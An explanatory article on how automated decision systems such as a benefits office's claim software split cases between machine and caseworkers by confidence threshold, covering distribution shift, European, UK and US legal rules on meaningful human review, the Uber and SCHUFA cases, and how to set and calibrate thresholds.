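# Human oversight thresholds in automated decision systems, and how human review is withdrawn and restored when inputs change

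## How decisions are divided between a machine and people

An automated decision system is software that decides cases or takes actions, some of them without human involvement. Lenders use these systems for loan applications, online platforms for posts that may break their rules, and public agencies for benefit claims. Many of these systems decide a case alone when their confidence is above a set threshold and send the rest to a person. The threshold affects both how many mistakes go out without anyone reviewing them and how much work staff have to do.

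In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. People can do this before the system goes into use, while it runs, or in audits afterwards. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, considers oversight most consequential while the system runs, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect.

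The definition covers software that follows fixed rules as well as software that learns from data. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, uses only fixed rules to automate more than two dozen types of decision, including awarding child benefit and denying social assistance to applicants who have not sent in bank statements. It automates these decisions only where the facts are beyond dispute. Such a system has little need for a confidence score, since a rule either settles the claim or leaves it to a caseworker. Scores matter when software has learned from past cases and can only estimate the right answer.

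### One claim through the system

Suppose a benefits office uses software that learned from past claims, and a tenant applies for help with the rent. The input is the tenant's whole file, which contains the form, payslips and tenancy agreement. The system uses it to compute a probability for each possible answer, say 0.97 for paying and 0.03 for refusing. The likelier answer becomes the output, and its probability becomes the confidence score. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence in this way for a family of models that pick from a fixed list of answers, as the largest of the probabilities, which sum to 1 over the list.

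The system acts without a person when a score is at or above a threshold, which the office has set at 0.95. The tenant's claim meets the threshold, so the system pays it. A second tenant's payslips do not match the declared income, and the probability for paying that claim is only 0.81, so a caseworker reviews it and decides. Sending a case to a person is called deferral, though some organisations call it escalation or referral.

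The same rule can be written as two thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system that uses a single probability that the answer is yes. It accepts a case at or above an upper threshold, rejects it below a lower one, and sends everything in between to a person. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 reproduce the office's rule almost exactly, since a claim with a 0.03 chance of being valid would be refused with a confidence of 0.97. An office can also set the two thresholds separately, so that it requires more certainty to refuse a claim than to pay one.

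Score thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the results. For example, the machine should be right in 95% of the cases it scores 0.95. Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration in their calculations and advise users of the method to check calibration before choosing thresholds.

Deferring to a person is also different from a model answering "I don't know". On knowledge questions, the models that Allahyar and colleagues built treat "I don't know" as a candidate answer with its own probability. A model could therefore answer "I don't know" with a confidence of 0.97, and a threshold that checks only confidence would accept that as a finished answer. An office that wants a person to see such cases needs an explicit rule for them.

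### The benefits office in numbers

On an ordinary day the office's figures look like this:

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Claims arriving per day | 10,000 |
| Threshold | 0.95 |
| Claims the system decides alone | 7,000 |
| Errors among those 7,000 | 70 |
| Claims deferred to caseworkers | 3,000 |
| Claims caseworkers can decide properly | 3,300 |

The automation rate is the share of cases that the system decides without a person, here 70%. The automated error rate is the share of errors among those cases, here 70 out of 7,000, or 1%. Research papers call these two quantities coverage and selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system as a pair of functions. The predictor *f* produces an answer, and the selector *g* equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage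 is the probability that *g*(*x*) = 1, and selective risk is the average loss over the cases where *g*(*x*) = 1. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer, selective risk equals the automated error rate. A more selective system answers fewer cases but can achieve a lower error rate.

The idea is old. *READY or Not* (2026) applies it to AI agents in companies under the name "selective autonomy" and traces it to C. K. Chow's optimal rule for rejecting a case.

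The machine's error rate can be 1% with a threshold of 0.95 because most of its 7,000 claims score above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, decisions on claims scored exactly 0.95 are wrong 5% of the time, but an average score of 0.99 across all 7,000 gives 70 errors. The 1% excludes the caseworkers' errors on their 3,000 claims, so the error rate for the whole office may differ.

The automation rate depends as much on the spread of the scores as on the threshold. Muric and Minton show this with their own record-matching software, which judges whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Most of its scores are very close to 0 or 1. Sending fewer than 3% of the pairs to people was enough for an estimated F1 score (a measure that counts both false matches and missed ones, with 1 as the best value) above 0.985. Muric and Minton had no correct answers for those pairs, so the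 estimate assumes that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes.

Review capacity is the number of cases that the available people can decide properly in a given time. The office can review 3,300 claims a day and defers 3,000 to reviewers, which leaves room for only 300 more. If the automation rate falls from 70% to 67%, the extra deferred claims will fill that room.

### Where the person stands

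Deferral by score is one of four common ways to combine software with people, and organisations often run more than one at once.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves every decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes its use of AI this way. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department is testing a model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, to review, while staff make all the decisions. A spokesperson told The Independent that a caseworker always makes the decision on a benefit award. The model still affects whose claims are reviewed. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people formally decide but mostly follow the machine's recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.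 In the invented office, staff would have to approve 10,000 decisions a day, but they can make only 3,300.

Under deferral, people decide only the cases that the system refers to them. The office works this way, so its caseworkers decide the claims where the system's confidence is lowest. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system is not fit for use if it needs frequent human intervention to function correctly or to avoid harm. This warning probably doesn't cover the planned deferral of 30% of claims, because those claims go to a person by design, before any harm occurs. It would apply more clearly to an office whose caseworkers spent the day reversing payments.

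A person can also watch the system at work and step in. The action goes ahead unless the watcher stops it, so this kind of oversight can fail if the watcher isn't paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on a phone. An office system that makes seven thousand decisions in an eight-hour day makes one about every four seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read the files. A watcher can follow totals instead, such as the share of refusals in the past hour, and the useful power is to halt all the automatic decisions.

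In the remaining arrangement, staff check decisions after the machine has made them. They review an audit sample of automated decisions, picked at random whatever their score. Under the EDPS checklist, the sampling rate should be defined, with 10% given as an example, and the sample should contain both positive and negative outcomes. Ten per cent of the office's automated decisions is 700 a day, more than twice its spare capacity of 300 reviews. If the office used all 300 on the sample, it would find about three errors a day.

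Reviewing complaints cannot replace checking a random sample of decisions for errors. On large online platforms, software may make the initial decision about a post, and EU law brings in "appropriately qualified staff" only afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A process that starts with an objection reveals only the errors that somebody noticed and contested. A benefits claimant who is overpaid, for example, has little reason to complain.

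The benefits office needs sampling alongside deferral because all 70 of its daily automated errors score 0.95 or more, so deferral sends none of them to a caseworker.

An older way to describe the division of work is a scale of levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the person. In between, the computer may act only if the person approves, act unless the person vetoes within a set time, or act and report afterwards. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can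 therefore be highly automated in analysis but barely automated in action. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The scale fits a threshold system awkwardly because the level changes from one case to the next. On the same day, the same office handled the first tenant's claim at a high level of automation and the second tenant's at a low one.

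### When the claims change

The office's figures come from a particular stream of claims. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that a system's builders used to develop and test it and the cases it now receives. Write *x* for the contents of a claim and *y* for the correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

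Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer for a claim with contents *x*, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of contents among claims whose correct answer is *y*. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes kinds of shift by which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, *p*(*y* | *x*), does not. If a delivery company turns its riders from employees into contractors, claims with irregular monthly earnings, once rare, might become a tenth of a benefits office's intake. The benefit rules are the same, so the same claim should still get the same answer, but the system has learned from few claims like these. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the problem with a model that learns to tell cats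 from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons.

Label shift is a change in *p*(*y*), the share of each outcome, while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. In a recession, the share of claims that deserve payment might rise from 60% to 75%, while valid and invalid claims each look as they did before. This changes how likely an unclear file is to deserve payment. If a type of file makes up the same share of valid claims as of invalid ones, 60% of such files would deserve payment before the recession and 75% during it, although no rule has changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which calls label shift prior probability shift, describes the difference between it and covariate shift as subtle.

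Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. In formal terms, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes while, in the pure case, *p*(*x*) does not. For example, if parliament lowers the monthly income limit for rent support from €1,500 to €1,400 in January, a claimant who earns €1,450 stops qualifying even though their file is identical to December's. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning process and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers.

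These three kinds of change often happen together. A recession that raises the share of valid claims will also bring in people who have never claimed before, and a government short of money may tighten the rules in the same year.

### One doubtful claim or a whole class of claims

Deferral and a general increase in human review are separate decisions, though people often confuse them. Deferral sends a single claim to a person because of that claim's score, while a general increase in review applies to a whole class of claims, or all of them, in response to a change in conditions. The EDPS describes both. Its example of deferral is a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the declared income and hands the case to a person. It separately asks for safeguards that halt or modify a system's actions under conditions the system cannot handle. The EDPS checklist similarly distinguishes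 the authority to override a single output from "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause the entire system over a suspected systemic problem without fear of reprisal.

The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that unusual claims will get low confidence scores and therefore be deferred to people. Systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may go on to decide the case if nobody has built in a way to hand it over.

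The new income limit shows how deferral can fail. Unless someone updates the software, a claim with an income of €1,450 may still score 0.98 in favour of payment. The system then pays it and every similar claim that day, and no caseworker sees them because none scores below 0.95. Someone has to know about the new law and order that all claims with incomes between €1,400 and €1,500 go to a person, whatever their score. If the system had been deciding 400 such claims a day on its own, this raises the caseworkers' daily load from 3,000 to 3,400, which is 100 more than they can decide properly.

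## Which decisions may be made without a person

After the income limit fell, someone at the benefits office had to order that certain claims go to a caseworker whatever their score. An office can make this kind of order permanent for whole types of decision, and it makes sense to do so before choosing a threshold, because a confidence score does not measure how a wrong answer would affect the claimant.

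In theory, the office could also use a threshold for grave decisions, requiring a higher score where an error would be worse. But it would have to quantify how bad the error would be, and it would have to trust the scores at the very top of the scale. One in a thousand decisions scored 0.999 should be wrong, so staff checking that rate would have to review several thousand to find a handful of errors. It is simpler, and probably safer, to rule out automation for grave decisions at any score.

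### What a wrong decision would do

The severity of an error depends partly on who suffers it. An award that is €10 a month too low inconveniences most tenants but leaves a few unable to pay a bill. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to consider how automated decision-making (ADM) affects a person's finances, job, health, education, housing, reputation and access to essential services (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). If an organisation cannot reliably identify who would suffer serious effects, the ICO advises it to apply its safeguards to everyone.

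Whether an error can be undone depends on how quickly someone finds it. If the office wrongly refuses rent support and corrects the mistake in two days, the tenant has lost little. After three months, the tenant may have lost the home, which a back payment won't restore. Even decisions that look temporary can have effects that can't be undone. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, and the drivers could not earn through the platform until the block ended. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, the Dutch authority counted even these temporary blocks as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. The EDPS gives a harsher case, in which a system picks out people for arrest and search, and officers release them after a human assessment, but only once they have already been arrested.

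To contest a decision, a person must know about it and the reasons for it, and must have evidence and access to somebody with the power to change the result. A refusal letter that names a missing document makes the decision easy to contest. A claimant can formally challenge a demand to repay benefits from six years ago, but may no longer have the payslips that would settle the matter.

Some errors never come to light. Suppose the office's software also chose which tenants to tell about a heating supplement. A tenant it wrongly passed over would have no letter to appeal and no reason to suspect a mistake. Where no complaint or later event would reveal an error, staff should either check a random sample of the software's decisions or make the decisions themselves.

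Under these tests, some refusals are better suited to automation than others. Kela's automatic refusals over missing bank statements do fairly well because the absence of a statement is a plain fact and the applicant can supply it, though even a short delay may hurt someone with no other income. A refusal based on software's inference that a tenant secretly lives with a partner does badly on every test except discovery, since the tenant will certainly notice. Stopping a payment that a household already relies on is worse still. Paying a new claim in full is the best candidate for automation, although recovering an overpayment a year later can also hurt the claimant.

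Each exclusion takes up caseworkers' time. If 300 of the office's 7,000 automatic decisions were refusals, sending those refusals to caseworkers would use up the spare capacity and leave nobody to check an audit sample. The office would then have to hire staff or let claims wait.

### Five sets of rules

By law, the office cannot make some of these choices itself. None of the rules below sets a confidence threshold, so no score is enough by itself to make a decision lawful. The rules differ in when they apply and whether anyone must act if the system gets worse.

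| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Duty if performance falls |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; negotiations on changes under way | None in the article |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027, with a longer period for existing ones | Monitor; suspend use if the system may present a risk |
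| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | In effect; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | Update the risk assessment after a material change |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Covers federal agencies; deadline for minimum practices passed in April 2026 | Monitor; stop using a system whose risks the agency cannot mitigate |

### When a score is already the decision

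Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and people who need money for rent can hardly consent freely, so in practice the office needs a law that authorises the automation.

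The EU Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing the contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's act counted as a decision, the agency would hold the explanation but owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

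The Court did not specify how heavily a recommendation must be relied on before it counts as the decision. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers saw a recommendation on each of the 3,000 deferred claims and almost always followed it. On the Court's reasoning, the recommendation might count as the decision, and the office would have automated all 10,000 claims even though caseworkers signed 3,000 of them. SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, so applying it inside one office is an inference. However, the EDPS recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it operated on its own. Its example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

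Article 22 does not require an organisation to monitor a system's performance or restore human review when performance drops. Article 35 comes closer because it requires an organisation to review its data protection impact assessment when the risk changes, but it does not require the organisation to stop using the system during that review.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position in October, and White's *EU member states finalize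 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks with the other EU institutions come next. The existing text applies until those talks finish.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has moved from banning significant automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting most of them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest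 together with a contract that requires the decision or a law that requires or authorises it. A British benefits office could therefore face stricter rules for a tenant whose award depends on a disability than for one who claims on income alone.

A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the Secretary of State may settle particular cases by regulation. Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not solely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a person who could have intervened but never did would satisfy the test.

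The ICO's draft guidance explains "meaningful" in more detail. A reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. A person has to review every decision this way before it takes effect. A manager who reads the attendance data and then decides to issue a lateness warning passes the test. A bank fails it if software sets credit limits and a human looks only when a customer objects. Ad hoc spot checks also fail because they miss some decisions, and human involvement in designing the system is not enough either.

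By this test, all 7,000 of the benefits office's automatic decisions are solely automated, because the manager set the 0.95 threshold long before any of the claims arrived and staff check the audit sample only after the decisions have gone out. The office still needs the sample to find errors, but it cannot count it as human involvement. Payments and refusals both need safeguards, since the ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. An agency with rules as plain as Kela's might rely on that exception.

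These rules may still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, describes the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a statutory code on the subject is also in preparation. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement the test of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Articles 22A to 22D don't require organisations to restore human review when a system's performance changes, though ministers have the power to add safeguards.

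### Token review and the Uber cases

It can be hard to tell real review from token review, as the Dutch litigation over Uber drivers shows. Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud sued, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber answered that the software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist team investigated before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part amounted to much more than a symbolic act, and it applied Article 22.

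On appeal, Uber's description of a procedure involving people was not enough. An organisation that expects such a challenge needs evidence of what its reviewers did. The ICO also advises keeping a record of how a human took part in each decision.

One useful figure is how often reviewers change the system's answer. Suppose the benefits office's 3,000 deferred claims have an average score of 0.80. If the scores are calibrated, about 600 of the system's suggested answers are wrong, and careful caseworkers should reverse roughly that many. If they reverse only 30, either the scores are far too low or the caseworkers are approving hundreds of errors a day. To find out which, somebody has to decide a sample of the claims where caseworkers accepted the suggestion again, without seeing what the system suggested.

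A much larger Uber case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. CNIL reports that the authority found a complete absence of human intervention, so the ruling was not about token review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the automated blocking to between 2018 and 2022. Drivers were blocked temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the authority found a separate breach because Uber failed to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Drivers who don't know that are poorly placed to contest them. Uber is appealing and maintains that people now take part in the decisions.

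Hennis, who writes for a consultancy, concludes from the fine that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, and should do so often enough to prove they can. That is sensible advice, but the 2023 judgment supports it better than the fine does, because a company with nobody reviewing its decisions would lose its case more easily than one whose reviewers agree with everything.

### Duties to monitor and to stop

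The EU's AI Act includes duties to act when a system goes wrong. It classes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

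Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The Act sets no error rate at which this duty applies. If the benefits office's automated error rate rose from 1% to 3%, wrong decisions would rise from 70 to 210 a day, and the managers would still have to judge whether this amounted to such a risk. They would do better to decide in advance the error rate at which they would suspend the system.

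These rules do not bind the office yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed both articles by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in sensitive fields such as benefits. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervision were late. A system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so an office that started its system today could wait more than three and a half years to comply.

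In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules apply to businesses, so they would cover a large lender or landlord but not a public benefits office. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, a test similar to the ICO's. A business covered by the rules must give notice before use, explain its decisions on request and let people opt out, although it may refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. When its processing changes materially, it has 45 days to update its risk assessment. The rules do not require businesses to suspend the technology or bring reviewers back.

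US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety, which covers many decisions about federal benefits. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards for changes in performance and context, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also have a plan to discontinue a system that does not perform at an appropriate level, and stop using it if they cannot mitigate the risk. Of the five sets of rules, this one ties stopping most directly to performance. However, each agency decides what level is appropriate, and a senior official can waive the minimum practices. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run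 many American benefit programmes.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

An oversight arrangement can formally satisfy rules like these and still catch few errors. The EDPS paper of September 2025 discusses twelve assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers flawed, and illustrates most of them with a case. It offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS chose cases in which oversight failed, so they show how it can fail but not how often it does.

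The assumption that a system will operate in the conditions its designers expected can be wrong. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and its driver died. The assumption that a system will hand unusual cases to people can also be wrong. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British health service used, missed signs of heart attacks and suggested to a woman with a breast lump that she might have hysteria.

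The EDPS considers it wrong to assume that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, or that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. Explanations of a system's output don't reliably help reviewers either. They tend to describe how the system handles routine cases, and an experiment with clinicians suggests that a tidy explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Reviewers may also lack the power to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no authority to change the algorithm. In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance,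 and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Those advisers would probably have failed the UK test of meaningful involvement, although they would have seemed to pass it based on their job descriptions.

The EDPS also rejects the belief that people and machines together produce better results than either alone. Boeing assumed that software on the 737 MAX would handle stabiliser adjustments and pilots would deal with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information to override the software in time, and two aircraft crashed. Human oversight cannot make up for a poor system either. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or the tools to challenge it. An office that decides eligibility may likewise be tempted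 to approve a weak system because it expects caseworkers to correct it. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, would instead require the institution to show first that its form of oversight works.

The remaining assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to do it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scored the risk of severe partner violence, and some followed it uncritically. A deeper difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, is that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then expects the same operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

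Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why a reviewer's intentions matter. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for volume. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, which is most of what the British and Californian tests require of a reviewer. The EDPS therefore adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues (2024): reviewers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A benefits office can meet the first three with software and written rules. To meet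 the fourth, it has to examine its own targets, because a caseworker whose manager counts closed claims per hour has a reason to accept the system's output.

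## Setting the confidence threshold

Once an office knows which decisions it may automate, it has to choose the confidence score at which the system decides without human review. The benefits office's threshold of 0.95 follows from estimates of what a mistake costs, what a review costs and how often caseworkers are right.

### When a review is worth its cost

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on this question to two papers by C. K. Chow, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow asked when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an input. The later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimal rule for refusing and relates the refusal rate to the error rate. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal. A benefits office also has to account for how often its caseworkers are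 wrong, because they decide the claims that the machine declines to classify.

For a single claim, let *p* be the machine's chance of being right, *q* the caseworker's chance of being right, *r* the cost of a review and *C* the cost of an error. If the system decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If a caseworker decides, the office pays for the review and still risks an error, so the expected cost is *r* + (1 − *q*)*C*. The system is the cheaper choice when

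(1 − *p*)*C* < *r* + (1 − *q*)*C*

Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives the rule:

automate when *p* > *q* − *r*/*C*

Suppose an error costs €500 on average, a review costs €10, and caseworkers are right 97% of the time. The threshold is then 0.97 − 10/500 = 0.95. At that score, letting the machine decide has an expected cost of €25 (5% of €500), the same as sending the case to a caseworker (€10 plus 3% of €500).

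A perfect reviewer would raise the threshold to 1 − 10/500 = 0.98, while one with *q* = 0.90 would lower it to 0.88. More accurate reviewers therefore justify less automation, because each review prevents more errors.

A higher error cost raises the threshold less than one might expect. If errors cost €2,000 each, the threshold rises only to 0.965. It can never exceed *q*, however large *C* becomes, because review gains nothing when the machine is more reliable than the caseworker. If errors cost less than about €21, the threshold drops below 0.5. With only two possible answers, the office should then defer nothing, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

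All of this depends on accurate inputs. *C* should include the harm to the claimant as well as the office's expense. An average of €500 can hide a few errors that leave someone without a home, which is a reason to exclude grave decisions beforehand. *q* should be caseworkers' accuracy on claims near the threshold. *READY or Not* points out that a threshold selects which cases people see, so reviewers' accuracy may change when the threshold does. An office that measures its staff's accuracy on ordinary claims will probably overestimate *q* for the hard ones.

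### The curve of errors against automation

To see what a threshold does to a whole day's work, the office can sort its claims by score and count the errors above each possible cut-off. Suppose the scores are calibrated and produce these figures:

| Threshold | Decided by the system | Errors among them | Automated error rate | Deferred | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 10,000 | 670 | 6.7% | 0 | €335,000 |
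| 0.90 | 7,800 | 130 | 1.7% | 2,200 | €120,000 |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 70 | 1.0% | 3,000 | €110,000 |
| 0.98 | 5,800 | 28 | 0.5% | 4,200 | €119,000 |
| Defer everything | 0 | 0 | – | 10,000 | €250,000 |

The cost covers the machine's errors, the reviews and the caseworkers' own errors. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.95 is the cheapest, as the rule predicts. At 0.95, caseworkers review 3,000 claims and make 90 errors, compared with the machine's 70. Raising the threshold to 0.98 reduces the machine's errors by 42, but caseworkers review 1,200 more claims and make 36 more errors, so the extra €12,000 of reviewing prevents six errors.

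A risk–coverage curve plots the automated error rate against the automation rate. The office's error rate is 0.5% at 58% automation, 1% at 70%, and 6.7% at full automation. How steeply the curve climbs depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carried no information, the error rate would be 6.7% at every threshold.

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ in how accurate they are on the cases they are most confident about. *READY or Not* compares AI models on a clinical audit, in which a model reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives its confidence as a percentage. On the 375 cases used for setting thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Among the half of the cases each was most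 confident about, GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time and Sonnet 5 83.7%.

A common measure of this ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.681 and GPT-5.4 had 0.601, neither of which is impressive. Across all 16 systems in the study, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated, so a buyer cannot tell from a system's accuracy how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy still matters, because the more accurate systems generally made fewer errors at a given automation rate.

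The scores must also vary enough to allow a choice of thresholds, because no threshold can separate cases that share a score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in the whole study, and some Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

The cost rule compares *p* with a number, so *p* has to be a real probability. Suppose the system is right on only 90% of the office's claims that it scores 0.95. It accepts each of them at an expected cost of €50, when a caseworker would cost €25. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

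To measure calibration, an office takes cases with known answers, groups them into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share of right answers. Averaging the gaps, with each band weighted by its number of cases, gives the expected calibration error. A study of flaws in steel shows how large it can be. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained a classifier to distinguish six kinds of surface defect and tested it on 270 images that it had not seen. It classified 268 correctly. The results by confidence band were:

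| Confidence score | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% | 35.1 |
| 0.60 to below 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 100% | 20.1 |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 93.1% | 100% | 6.9 |

The weighted gap is about 19 points, all of it from underconfidence. The researchers had picked the 0.90 threshold during development without a systematic search. It sent 237 of the 270 images to people, though the classifier had classified 235 of those correctly. Both errors had scores below 0.60.

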